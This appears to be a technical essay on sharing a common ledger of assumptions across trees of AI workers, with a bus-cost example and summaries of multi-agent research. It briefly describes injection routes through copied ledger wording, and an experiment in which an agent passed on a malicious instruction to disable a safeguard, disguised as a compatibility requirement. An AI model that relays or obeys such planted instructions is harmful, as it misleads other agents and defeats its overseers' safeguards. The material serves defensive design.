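The parent writes the ledger but may draw on other sources, such as a supplier's brochure or a new choice a worker has reported. If it copies their wording, someone outside the tree, or a single confused branch, can in effect write to every worker. The parent can reduce this risk by restating each entry in its own words and keeping it to about a sentence. Entries with fixed options leave the least room for other content.

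Having only one text to inspect is an advantage, though. Spending an extra minute on each of 781 questions would take 13 hours, which is enough time to review a single ledger extremely thoroughly. But the reviewers have to read the ledger too, so an entry that could corrupt the workers might corrupt the reviewers first. For this reason, Christiano wanted a method that would remove vulnerabilities without anyone having to identify them. Careful review can't do that, but keeping messages small could if it worked.

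### What a worker with ten words can't do

The low-bandwidth version may retain too little human competence to be useful. The standard example is a translator who can render a French sentence in English without being able to explain how, and who can use that knowledge only by looking at the whole sentence. If the system gives each worker only a few words at a time, no worker can use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this and expected the quality of translation to fall, perhaps until the system had no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that even such an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries, could learn to safely use outside sources, including human experts.

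Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, replied that the same loss would affect the ability to understand a request and the ability to be helpful. To help someone well, a person forms a picture of what the other wants, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the other's values and continued control of the situation. Much of this depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. (Dai later added that the post used "corrigibility" in a somewhat different sense from Christiano's.)

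Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings, so Dai expects this kind of overseer to be too literal and to misread requests without realising it. The original mistake in the bus tree was similar, because neither worker saw that a 12-year saving could mean two different things. A low-bandwidth worker therefore needs a ledger more than a high-bandwidth worker does, but its context has almost no room for one.

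Outside experts don't obviously solve this. Dai argues that if the system learns from them in large chunks, it risks corrupting them and then learning from the corrupted experts. If it learns in small chunks, it again misses what they can't put into words.

In the comments, Saunders suggested that preparation could make up for some of the loss. The test would be whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could train a person with 15 minutes, and a group of assistants, to spot an ambiguity, rather than whether that person could spot it without such help. Dai answered that people who follow such training on tiny inputs are "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that one might as well run on a computer. Christiano replied that the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, in which case amplification could provide a fast approximation. He also thought that even small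 inputs would let people do much more than hand-written code could. But he conceded that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities at the start and would have to get better at this as it was amplified.

Christiano's evidence that small pieces can add up came from a game that Saunders quotes. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defend this by describing the lines around an ear, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. Dai objected that this works only for differences people can describe. People can reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to explain how.

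In the comments under Dai's post, Saunders was unsure whether any middle position would be both competent enough and safe enough. A ledger is one attempt at such a position, since it gives each worker some of the missing context in writing. But it can include only what somebody has managed to write down, so it would help with the two meanings of a 12-year saving but not with the two faces.

### Constraints that belong in every question

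Small contexts can also cause harm without an attack. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of a group trying to raise YouTube's revenue. Some members propose increasing the number of views, and others pursue this subgoal skilfully without knowing its purpose, counting every view three times. They all mean well, but they work against the person they are trying to help. The FAQ calls it an open question how to make a group more capable while preserving its members' good intentions. A short global constraint against counting anything twice, or a line explaining what the views were for, would have prevented this mistake.

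Christiano's advice to the people at the nodes amounts to a partial broadcast. In his exchange with Dai, he says that anyone in the tree should ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast corrigibly, or for each method along with its advantages and drawbacks, rather than simply for the fastest way. Similarly, a worker who has an estimate of the user's values should ask what to do given that the estimate is only a best guess, rather than what behaviour is best according to those values. Like the status field in a ledger, that wording stops the next worker from treating a guess as settled. Christiano thought it looked feasible to carry such a constraint through every step, but he wasn't sure.

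If the same words accompanied every question, they would reveal nothing about any particular parent question, so including them would make no difference on his measure. Sending "Count every cost once" with the bus questions would reveal almost as little. A2 reveals more, because any worker who reads about exhaust fluid can tell that the larger question involves diesel vehicles.

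## Can a node use the list without reading all of it?

Most workers in a large tree need only a few entries from the list. A worker multiplying $24,000 by an annuity factor, for example, doesn't need a rule about exhaust fluid. Designers have proposed several ways to give workers less than the whole list. The parent can choose entries for each worker, or send a reference that the worker opens if necessary. Workers can also keep a common log and read only the new entries. If the shared text is too long for anyone to read, they can consult it through helpers.

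### The parent chooses the entries

The scope field makes this fairly simple. A2 applies to fuel and maintenance, so the parent attaches it only to those two questions.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*, describe a system that makes all such choices in advance. Its workers are AI agents that operate computers through the screen, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). Nobody can merge two of these machines once they have diverged. One chain of workers, the "spine", therefore continues on the same machine and keeps its open tabs and logins. All the other workers use temporary machines and pass on only text or files, as follows:

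1. A manager model reads the whole task and writes a plan. For each subtask, it declares the outputs the worker will produce, giving each a unique name and a one-line description. It also lists the inputs the worker needs, which must be outputs of other subtasks.
2. An ordinary program, with no language model, checks that every input matches a declared output.
3. When a worker's inputs are ready, the system copies their text into its instructions. The worker doesn't search for anything and doesn't see the other outputs.
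4. The manager returns at the end to combine the results.

In the bus tree, a worker who looked up the route's mileage might declare an output called "route: miles a year". The plan would list it as an input for fuel and maintenance but not for the worker with the annuity factor.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with a single agent and with MACU, an earlier system whose manager inspects results and relays information throughout the job. The table gives success rates on 200 long tasks.

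| Model doing the subtasks | One agent | MACU | Spine-Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.0% | 28.5% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.0% | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 55.0% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

The manager also processed about a fifth as many tokens as MACU's manager. Part of the improvement came from keeping tabs and logins on the spine, which is separate from choosing what each worker reads. On a subset of 45 tasks, MACU succeeded on 26 and the full system on 33. A version without the spine, whose workers shared only their declared outputs, succeeded on 30.

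The program in step 2 can reject an input that doesn't exist, but it can't detect one the manager failed to list, so the quality of the plan depends on the manager. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini as manager, success on the 45 tasks fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The plans had nearly the same shape, so the researchers suspect that the instructions and the final summaries got worse.

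Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the value of selection more directly in *AOrchestra*. They gave the same subagents only an instruction, the orchestrator's entire history, or the parts of that history that the orchestrator considered relevant. On 50 questions that required web searches and work with files, the reported scores were 86%, 84% and 96%. These equal 43, 42 and 48 correct answers, though the breakdown by difficulty fits 42, 42 and 46. Selection helped, but it added only four to six correct answers.

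Filtering keeps each worker's reading short as long as few entries apply to it, but parents still have to read the whole list to choose from it. Suppose the 600-token ledger for the 781-node tree has 12 entries, and each of the 625 nodes at the bottom needs three. Those nodes read 150 tokens each instead of 600, while the other 156 nodes, all parents, still read 600 each. The total falls from 468,600 tokens to 187,350.

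Parents could instead choose from only the entries they received. Then an entry that the root does not pass to one child would be missing from all 156 nodes in that branch. A program that matches scope labels would avoid both problems if every question had the correct label.

### The node follows a reference

Meta-execution, Christiano's proposed procedure for splitting up queries, lets a worker handle a text without reading it. A message consists of text and pointers, and each pointer stands for another message or for an agent. The worker can see a pointer but not what it stands for. It can open the pointer, or include it unopened in a question to a fresh copy of itself. Each action uses part of a fixed budget, which the worker has to share with any copy it consults.

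Suppose the maintenance worker receives the question "How much would the electric bus save on maintenance over 12 years, given [list]?", where [list] is a pointer to the ledger. It might proceed like this:

1. The worker notices that a 12-year total could be discounted or undiscounted.
2. Without opening the list, it asks a fresh copy, "Which entry in [list] covers turning yearly savings into a total?"
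3. The copy opens [list] and finds three headings, each with its own pointer: what to count, prices and discounting, and the route. It opens the second.
4. There it finds A3 and A4, and it replies with a pointer to A4.
5. The worker opens A4, learns that the city has not chosen a rate, and answers "$8,000 a year, following A4, version 1".

Neither of them read the entries on exhaust fluid, the route or the battery. A fuel worker with the same pointer would find the same text, because nobody can change a message in meta-execution after writing it.

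This method limits what each node reads no matter how long the list becomes. If every message holds at most four pointers, a reader can reach any of 1,024 entries in five steps. But the tree as a whole may not read any less. If a lookup takes about 200 tokens of questions, headings and replies, three lookups use as many tokens as reading the 600-token ledger once. For a list that short, pointers mainly spread the reading over more nodes.

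Many coding agents now use a simpler version, called progressive disclosure, for "skills", which are stored packages of instructions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the model first sees a skill's name and a brief description, then loads the details only if it needs them. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compared this with loading every skill in full. Progressive disclosure saved tokens with skill libraries of every size, and it found the right skill at least as well in all but one set-up. With every skill loaded in full, one model, Qwen3-14B, scored 1 out of 1 for finding the right skill among five, but only 0.125 among 50. But progressive disclosure needs an extra call to the model to choose a skill, which often makes the agent slower.

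### Workers read what is new in a shared log

With filtering and pointers, someone has to write the list before the workers can use it. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* describes DeLM, a system with no parent, in which the workers write the list as they go. Several workers share a task, claim pieces of it from a queue, and post short entries to a log that they can extend but not edit.

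A FACT entry records something an agent has observed, and a FAIL entry records an approach or hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. The agent aims to keep the finding to about 400 characters, and adds a scope of about 120 characters and evidence of about 200.

An agent sees the whole log the first time it reads it. On later reads, it sees only new entries and changes in who is doing what. Code and other long material stay in attached files, which the agent can open. Agents read the log when they start, before each new subproblem, before they assemble their solution and before they submit it.

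One example task was to speed up searches in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The obvious fix was to combine several filters into one, but this gives wrong results for some kinds of data. In a run of AOrchestra, a subagent found this problem, but the orchestrator treated it as a trade-off and the run failed. In a DeLM run, one agent posted the unsafe case as a FAIL, along with a FACT that named a function for identifying safe cases. Another agent then used these entries to speed up only the safe searches. A log can therefore preserve a constraint better than a parent's retelling does, though this is a single example selected for the paper.

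The main experiments used ten long tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Arrangement | GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench | Opus 5.5, Terminal-Bench | GPT-6 Astra, DeepSWE | Opus 5.5, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| One agent with its own subagents | 71.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
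| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 88.3% |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, going from two DeLM agents to four lowered accuracy by three to four points. The paper attributes the drop to each agent building less of its own solution and taking more from the others, which makes the pieces harder to fit together and means one faulty result can spoil several solutions. The explanation is plausible, but the drop is no larger than the variation between runs. On DeepSWE, accuracy fell by eight points with one model and rose by more than two with the other.

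The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents finished 1.54 times as fast as a single agent on Terminal-Bench, and with Opus 5.5 they finished 2.02 times as fast.

| Change to DeLM with two agents | Speed, GPT-6 Astra | Speed, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages instead of a log | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Agents publish only finished work | 0.98 | 0.93 |
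| Agents can't see what others are doing | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Each change removed nearly all the gain in speed, but none lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points. Two DeLM agents were 12 to 13 points more accurate than one ordinary agent, so the log by itself may explain only a small part of that difference. The parts may also be able to partly replace one another.

DeLM was also tested on answering questions, which is closer to the bus tree than coding is. On 125 questions about sets of long documents, it beat the best alternative by 3.6 to 5.7 points with each of four models. On a benchmark that requires exact counting and comparison, it scored 53.3%, while a method that lets the model process text with code scored 56.0%. A combination of the two scored 64.0%. The bus workers could therefore use a log to share evidence about repairs, but a program should add up the savings.

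Reading only new entries keeps an agent from rereading old ones but does not limit how much it reads in total. The final log averaged between 4,700 and 7,500 tokens with two agents and between 10,400 and 14,500 with four, and most of it entered each agent's context once. The saving also depends on agents continuing to work and remembering what they have read. A bus worker answers one question and stops, so its only read would cover everything posted so far. If each of the 781 nodes posted a single 50-token entry, the last worker to start might have to read about 39,000 tokens, 65 times the length of the original ledger.

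### A text too long for any node

Christiano's "learning the prior" is designed for shared texts that might be as long as a library, and it includes a way to choose the text. Suppose someone has a collection *D* of past questions with known answers and wants to answer somewhat different new questions. A model trained directly on *D* would apply assumptions that nobody can inspect. Christiano wanted to put the assumptions into a readable text, *Z*, and have people, or models that imitate them, answer every later question taking *Z* as given.

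This requires two kinds of human judgment. Prior(*Z*) is how likely *Z* seems before anyone looks at the data. P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is how likely answer *y* to question *x* would be if *Z* were true, and a model *f* learns to predict this second judgment. The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

where the sum covers all the past questions in *D*. The first term favours assumptions that are plausible in themselves, and the second favours assumptions that make the known answers unsurprising.

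As an invented example, suppose that *D* contains three repair bills from another city's electric buses and that there are two candidate texts.

| Candidate *Z* | Prior(*Z*) | Probability of each known bill, given *Z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric buses need half as many brake repairs as diesel ones | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | −3.9 |
| Electric buses need as many brake repairs as diesel ones | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | −5.7 |

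The first text wins, although people at first thought it less likely. Nobody had to consider more than one bill at a time, and every worker in the bus tree would now use the same assumption about brakes. The method works for facts and estimates, but it can't settle A4, because no repair bill shows how the city should weigh money now against money later.

A short *Z* is a list sent to every node. If *Z* is very long, a model can stand in for it and supply any part on request. A worker then consults it through a tree of helpers, or through a debate in which two models quote short passages to support different answers. The person judging the debate reads only those passages, so each node needs to read only a little to answer a question.

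It is much harder to judge Prior(*Z*) in small pieces. Suppose that *Z* contains these three statements:

- The bus will run 40,000 miles a year.
- The warranty covers the battery for all 12 years.
- The warranty ends at 400,000 miles.

Any two of them can be true together, but not all three, since the bus would cover 480,000 miles in 12 years. A helper who compared statements two at a time would approve every pair. Some contradictions appear only when even more statements are combined, so no fixed number of statements per helper is always enough. Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing a huge *Z* into a model, and turned to the case where people have time to examine the whole text.

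### Who has to notice that a choice is shared?

The maintenance worker in the meta-execution example opened the list only because it had noticed that "over 12 years" has two readings. A worker that takes the phrase to mean "multiply by 12" has no reason to look anything up, so it returns $96,000 without following the pointer to A4.

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test of this problem. Vercel, which develops the website-building toolkit Next.js, gave coding agents tasks that used Next.js features too new to be in their training data.

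| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation it could open | 53% |
| The same, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation, always in its context | 100% |

In Vercel's tests, agents that could open documentation never did so in 56% of cases. Telling them to open it raised use to over 95%, but the results depended on how the instruction was worded. In one task, an agent told to read the documentation first wrote the right page but missed a necessary change to the project's settings, while an agent that explored the project first got both right. Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, and its pass rates are all consistent with a set of only 19. Newer models may also look things up more readily.

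Agents in a group can have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used puzzles in which each of four agents had seven shared facts and one fact that the others lacked. Agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before any discussion, and 73.3% of the time when each had all the facts. The low score was expected because the puzzles were designed to be nearly impossible without the missing facts. The paper attributes the failures that remained to poor exploration by agents who could not see that their information differed.

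Each method of shortening the ledger relies on somebody to notice that a choice is shared:

| Method | Who has to notice, and when |
|---|---|
| Filtering by scope | The parent, before it sends the question |
| Pointers | The worker, before it settles on an answer |
| Shared log | The worker who makes the choice, in time to post it |
| Long shared text | Whoever consults the text on a worker's behalf |

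DeLM's fixed reading times help because an agent doesn't have to suspect anything before it reads. But if the maintenance worker doesn't realise it has made a choice about discounting, it won't post an entry for the fuel worker to find.

Learning the prior gives a partial answer. If all the past answers in *D* were discounted totals, a text that didn't mention discounting would predict them badly, so the search would favour one that did, but somebody or something would still have to propose that text. Debate may also help when workers consult a long *Z*, because each debater has a reason to point out entries the other has ignored.

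A node may find the right entry and still misapply it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents often had plausible guidance but applied it mechanically, missed a condition or carried over assumptions that no longer held. This is another reason to send each entry with its scope, even if the scope has already been used to filter the list.

### A missed entry or an unneeded one

Adding an unneeded 50-token entry to all 781 questions takes 39,050 tokens, which cost about 31 cents at $8 per million without caching. If the city's true discount rate is 5%, a missing A4 could lead the city to buy a bus that loses $7,300. On price alone, sending A4 with every question is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of preventing that mistake.

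Distraction is the more serious cost. Suppose an entry matters to *n* of the tree's *N* nodes, and that each of those *n* goes wrong with probability *m* if it doesn't have the entry. Suppose also that one more entry to read gives every node an extra probability *q* of making some other mistake. Sending the entry to everyone then causes fewer mistakes than leaving it out if

*n* × *m* > *N* × *q*

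If *q* is one in a thousand, a broadcast to 781 nodes causes about 0.8 extra mistakes on average. If A2 matters to only two nodes, and each has an even chance of going wrong without it, leaving it out causes one mistake on average. The two options are almost equally bad, and it would be better to send A2 only to those two nodes. A3, the assumption about today's prices, might matter to 400 nodes. If each of them also has an even chance of going wrong without it, leaving it out would cause about 200 mistakes, so it should go to everyone.

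These numbers are invented, and the formula treats all mistakes as equal. A distracted worker probably makes roughly random errors, which repetition and voting can remove, but a worker without the entry may make the same mistake every time. So a parent that is unsure whether a short entry applies should usually send it. Ruan and colleagues found that subagents with too much context did about as badly as those with none. That doesn't contradict this advice, because the unneeded material in their experiment was the orchestrator's entire history rather than a sentence or two.

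A compromise is to filter the full entries but send every node a short index of the whole list, as Vercel did with its documentation. An index of 12 entries might take 80 tokens. Each title should describe when a worker needs the entry. "Turning yearly savings into a total: see A4" could alert a worker who was about to multiply by 12, while "Finance: see A4" probably wouldn't.

The index also grows with the list, so it doesn't put a fixed limit on how much each node reads. *SkillBrowser* (2026) varied only the number of skill descriptions shown to a model during medical calculations. With four descriptions, Qwen3-8B, a small model, loaded the skill it needed 76.1% of the time. With 32, this fell to 48.7%, and its accuracy fell from 68.6% to 58.6%. Stronger models can probably handle longer indexes, but a ledger with hundreds of entries would still need headings within headings, as in meta-execution,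 and the worker could open the wrong one at any level.

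## What happens when an entry is wrong or has to change?

If an entry is false, a worker who applies it correctly will still give a wrong answer, and checkers who have read the same entry may approve it.

Suppose that checkers vote on whether a step is right, and that each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the ledger contains a false entry that misleads all of them. The chance of a wrong majority becomes

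0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. More checkers barely help, because nobody who reads the false entry can outvote it.

| Checkers | Wrong majority, independent mistakes | Wrong majority, with a 5% chance of a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Agreement among checkers is therefore weaker evidence when they share the ledger. Three checkers who all agree are wrong about once in 730 cases if they are independent, but about once in 15 if they share the ledger. With five checkers who share it, a four-to-one majority is more reliable than a unanimous vote. The majority is wrong about once in 730 cases and the unanimous vote about once in 12, because a false entry would mislead all five checkers into agreeing on a wrong answer.

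The 5% figure and the assumption that a false entry misleads everybody are both invented, but Xue and colleagues provide rough evidence on both. In their system, an agent that shares a finding about the code can attach a short test of it, and the software runs the test before passing the finding on. In one set of runs, these tests rejected 14% of the findings that agents tried to share, though faulty tests may have caused some of the rejections. A 5% chance of error in an unchecked factual entry is therefore plausible.

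They also tested how false requirements spread by telling one agent in each team to pass on a malicious change, such as disabling a safeguard, as something the other modules needed for compatibility. In teams that used ordinary messages, the instruction reached other agents in 19 of 20 cases, but they acted on it in only 8. A worker would have much less reason to suspect a wrong mileage figure, and an entry marked "adopted" might have more authority than a colleague's message. With contracts, none of the instructions got through, but only because the agents could not send messages. The researchers did not test false information planted in the contracts or findings themselves.

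### Looking for a false entry

Checkers who haven't read the ledger can't be misled by its mistakes. If only one of three checkers works without it, the two who have read a false entry still outvote the third. If two of the three work without the ledger and still err 10% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority falls from 7.7% to 3.6%. But they may make more errors without the context, and once their error rate passes about 18%, the vote is less reliable than if all three had read the ledger.

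They are also poor judges of conventions. Without A4, a checker would probably reject "$8,000 a year" as an answer to a question about 12 years. It makes more sense to ask them factual questions, such as how many miles a year a bus on the downtown route covers, and compare the answer with A5. If the two differ, the parent should go back to the source rather than count votes. The question must leave out the figure of 40,000, since fresh contexts protected models from a user's suggestion only when the suggestion was left out. The checker also needs a different source, because it would otherwise repeat any error in the original one.

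Rerunning part of the tree with a changed entry shows how much the entry matters. Suppose the parent replaces the downtown route with a suburban one of 25,000 miles a year. At 40 cents a mile, the fuel saving falls from $16,000 a year to $10,000. Even if the maintenance saving stayed at $8,000 a year, the total savings over 12 years would be $216,000 before discounting, less than the extra $220,000 that the bus costs. The choice of route can therefore reverse the conclusion, while moving exhaust fluid from fuel to maintenance leaves the total unchanged. The parent should spend its time confirming the route (A5) rather than the category for exhaust fluid (A2).

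A rerun can't show which route is correct. It can also miss two entries that matter only in combination, and an unchanged answer may mean that the worker ignored the entry. A rerun still helps decide where to look, and it takes little work because only the branches that use an entry have to run again.

### What a local check proves

A checker who takes the ledger as given and approves "$16,000 a year" has shown that the answer is correct if the ledger's entries are correct, but checking the entries themselves is a separate task.

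Program verification has a theory of such conditional results, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (2000) explain the need for it in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*. One component of a design often meets its requirements only if the other components give it suitable inputs. To verify it alone, an engineer has to assume something about those inputs, then check that the other components satisfy the assumption. As an example, they verify a three-stage processor pipeline one stage at a time.

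In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) write {*f*} *M* {*g*} to mean that component *M* guarantees *g* whenever the assumption *f* holds. The simplest rule combines two such results. If {*f*} *M*₁ {*h*} and {*h*} *M*₂ {*g*}, then the two components together guarantee *g* whenever *f* holds.

In the bus tree, *M*₁ could be a worker who calculates the mileage from the city's timetable, and *M*₂ the fuel worker:

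| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *f* | The published timetable stays in force |
| *h* | The bus runs 40,000 miles a year |
| *g* | The electric bus saves $16,000 a year on fuel |

The combined result no longer assumes *h*, because *M*₁ has established it, but it still assumes *f*. If the parent writes *h* into the ledger and nobody does the work of *M*₁, every answer that uses the mileage remains conditional on *h*.

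Circular support can hide this gap. Suppose the fuel worker justifies the 40,000-mile figure by citing the maintenance answer, and the maintenance worker justifies it by citing the fuel answer. Each step passes its check, and two branches seem to confirm the same number, but nobody has looked at a timetable. Namjoshi and Trefler note that such mutual dependence is a known source of false conclusions in program verification.

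Some circular arguments are valid, though. Namjoshi and Trefler describe a rule for two components that rely on each other over time. Each must meet its guarantee at any given moment if the other has met its own at all earlier moments. The first moment has no earlier ones, so both guarantees must hold then unconditionally. They therefore hold at the second moment, then the third, and so on. For example, a battery might stay healthy in any year if the depot has serviced it in every earlier year, and the depot might be able to afford the service in any year if the battery has stayed healthy in every earlier year. This argument works because both claims hold in the first year without relying on each other, which gives it a starting point that the argument about mileage lacks.

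They also found that several rules in practical use are incomplete, meaning that some true facts about a combined system can't be proved with them. Their own rule solves this by adding helper statements that need to mention only the variables the components share. By analogy, a ledger should need to describe only what the branches have in common, not how each branch does its work.

### Checking the list itself

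Entries can also contradict one another. A worker who uses only two entries is unlikely to notice, so somebody has to check the whole list.

Comparing every pair of entries is a sensible way to start looking for contradictions. De Kleer (1986) notes that contradictions involving only one or two assumptions are common in *An Assumption-based TMS*, which describes a program for keeping track of assumptions. A ledger with 40 entries has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. At 150 tokens per comparison, checking them all takes 117,000 tokens, which costs about 94 cents at $8 per million.

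But checking pairs would miss a clash like the one between the three statements about the battery warranty. Forty entries contain 9,880 groups of three and more than a trillion groups in total. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions that cannot all be true a *nogood*. Adding assumptions to a nogood can't make it consistent, so in his example with five assumptions, A to E, recording {A, B, E} also rules out {A, B, C, E}, {A, B, D, E} and the full set of five.

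A few workers can look for contradictions by reading the entire list, since 40 entries at 50 tokens each make only 2,000 tokens. This avoids having to test a trillion groups of entries. These workers would have more context than anyone else in the tree, but only for this one job. The parent could also write entries about quantities and dates as equations and have a program search for values that satisfy all of them.

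A consistent list can still be false, so somebody also has to open the source for every factual entry and confirm the entry there. Local checks can't replace this step, however many there are. In a tree of 781 nodes, it takes little effort compared with the work that relies on the list.

### Which answers does a change affect?

When a checker finds a false entry, or the city chooses a different route, some of the finished answers go out of date. The parent needs to find those answers without redoing the whole tree.

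Programs called truth maintenance systems record why each conclusion holds. Early ones kept a single consistent set of beliefs. When they met a contradiction, they had to drop a belief and rebuild the set. It was also hard to go back to an earlier state or compare two possibilities. De Kleer's assumption-based system instead gives every conclusion a *label*, which lists the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. A conclusion holds whenever all the assumptions in at least one of its sets hold.

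Suppose the bus ledger has two new entries. A7 is that the manufacturer's energy figures are accurate, and A8 is that a trial in another city is a fair guide. Both sources happen to give a fuel saving of 40 cents a mile. The table leaves out A1, A3 and A4, since every answer depends on them.

| Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|
| Fuel saving of 40 cents a mile | {A2, A7} or {A2, A8} |
| Fuel saving of $16,000 a year | {A2, A5, A7} or {A2, A5, A8} |
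| Inspection saving of $2,000 a year | none of these entries |
| Saving on brakes and other wear of $6,000 a year | {A5} |
| Maintenance saving of $8,000 a year | {A2, A5} |
| Total saving of $24,000 a year | {A2, A5, A7} or {A2, A5, A8} |

The maintenance total depends on A2 because it leaves out exhaust fluid. To label the overall total, the system merges each set in the fuel label with each set in the maintenance label. It then deletes any set that contains a nogood or a smaller set already in the label.

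Now the city replaces the downtown route with the suburban one. Four answers are labeled as depending on A5, so they have to change, but the saving per mile and the inspection saving stay the same. The annual saving on fuel falls to $10,000, on wear to $3,750 if it is proportional to mileage, and on maintenance to $5,750. The new total saving is $15,750 a year, or $189,000 over 12 years, so the bus loses $31,000 even before discounting.

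If the manufacturer instead admits that its figures were wrong, nothing changes, because every label that contains A7 has an alternative with A8. A parent that had recorded only which entries each worker cited might have redone the fuel branch unnecessarily.

A contradiction doesn't have to stop the work either. De Kleer points out that two incompatible assumptions spoil only the conclusions that need both, and the rest remain useful. His labels also expose circular support. If two conclusions are justified only by each other, their labels stay empty, as they would for the two workers who cited each other's mileage.

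He advises against deleting a line of reasoning, because the system may then have to revise its list of nogoods and, after that, almost any label. Attaching an extra assumption to the reasoning from the start is better, because that assumption can be rejected if necessary. Keeping A6 in a ledger and marking it "withdrawn" is similar.

With *n* assumptions there are 2^*n* possible combinations, but de Kleer reports that the method is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most problems require the system to consider only a small fraction of the combinations. For language models, the bigger difficulty is getting the labels right. His program receives every dependency from the software that draws the conclusions, while a language model may rely on an entry without citing it, or on an assumption that isn't in the ledger.

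If every worker reads the whole list, any entry could have influenced any answer, so the only completely safe response to a change is to redo everything. Filtering the list makes it easier to tell what a change affects, because a worker who received only A3 and A5, for example, can't have relied directly on A2.

### Tracking each answer or redoing the branch

*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) addresses a similar problem in agents that divide a task into nested subtasks. One of these agents flies a simulated fighter aircraft. It counts the enemy planes, finds that they outnumber its own side, and chooses a defensive attack. If an enemy plane then flees, the count is wrong, but the agent may keep acting on it.

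Writing rules for every such case was slow, and the rules were never complete. The researchers next tried to record what each assumption in a subtask depended on, so that a change would remove only the affected ones. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the agent's computing time and used more and more memory, so they gave it up. Instead, they kept one combined list of dependencies for each subtask and discarded the whole subtask when anything on the list changed.

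Restarting the subtask took less computing time but repeated work that was still valid. In a simple block-stacking task, agents made 141 decisions on average instead of 87, though they used slightly less computing time. In simulated air combat, the lead pilot's computing time fell by 39%, but the average time to launch a missile rose from 0.27 to 0.95 seconds, partly because small changes in the situation kept triggering restarts.

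The tradeoff is different in a tree of language models, where listing a few identifiers takes perhaps 20 tokens and redoing an answer takes another call to the model. This favours tracking individual answers, but redoing a whole branch works even when workers have forgotten to cite an assumption they used. A parent might track individual answers for conventions such as A2 and redo the whole branch when a major fact such as the route changes.

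Rechecking can also stop early. If exhaust fluid moves from fuel to maintenance, both of those answers change but their total doesn't, so the answers above the total don't need rechecking.

### Assuming first and rechecking later

*VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents routinely work from assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. The agents prove properties of C programs, such as that a program never divides by zero or uses invalid memory. Each function, a named piece of the program, has a contract stating what it requires from the code that calls it and what it guarantees in return. A verification program called Frama-C/WP checks the proofs.

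Earlier systems prove the innermost functions first, so an agent working on an outer function has to wait for the contracts of the functions it calls. In VERDICT, every function has its own agent, and an agent can start before those contracts exist:

1. It reads the code of the functions it calls and writes provisional contracts for them.
2. It writes a contract for its own function, tries to prove it under those assumptions, and publishes it.
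3. When the real contract for a called function appears or changes, the agent receives a "Supply" event and rechecks the affected parts of its proof.
4. If a contract is not good enough, the agent can send a "Demand" event, asking the owner to guarantee more or require less.

Only the owner can change a contract. Otherwise, two callers might revise it at the same time in incompatible ways.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 15 real programs. The largest, which reads the certificates used to identify websites, has 210 functions and over 20,000 lines. These are averages over three runs with Claude Opus 4.5:

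| System | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract and loop goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 339 minutes |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 4,209 minutes |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 1,063 minutes |

PREGUSS and SpecSyn both work from the inner functions outwards. VERDICT was 12 times as fast as PREGUSS on this program but cost 2.7 times as much.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. On two modules with call chains 8 and 10 levels deep, removing Demand events cut the share of contract and loop goals proved from 99.7% to 81% with Opus 4.5 and 84% with Sonnet 4.6. On four programs with chains at most four levels deep, it made almost no difference. Each of these comparisons used one run per model. Without provisional contracts, the agents still proved over 99% of the goals on the two deep modules, but they took longer because they had to settle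 more dependencies one after another. The researchers did not remove Supply events, because agents could then keep proofs that relied on contracts no longer in force.

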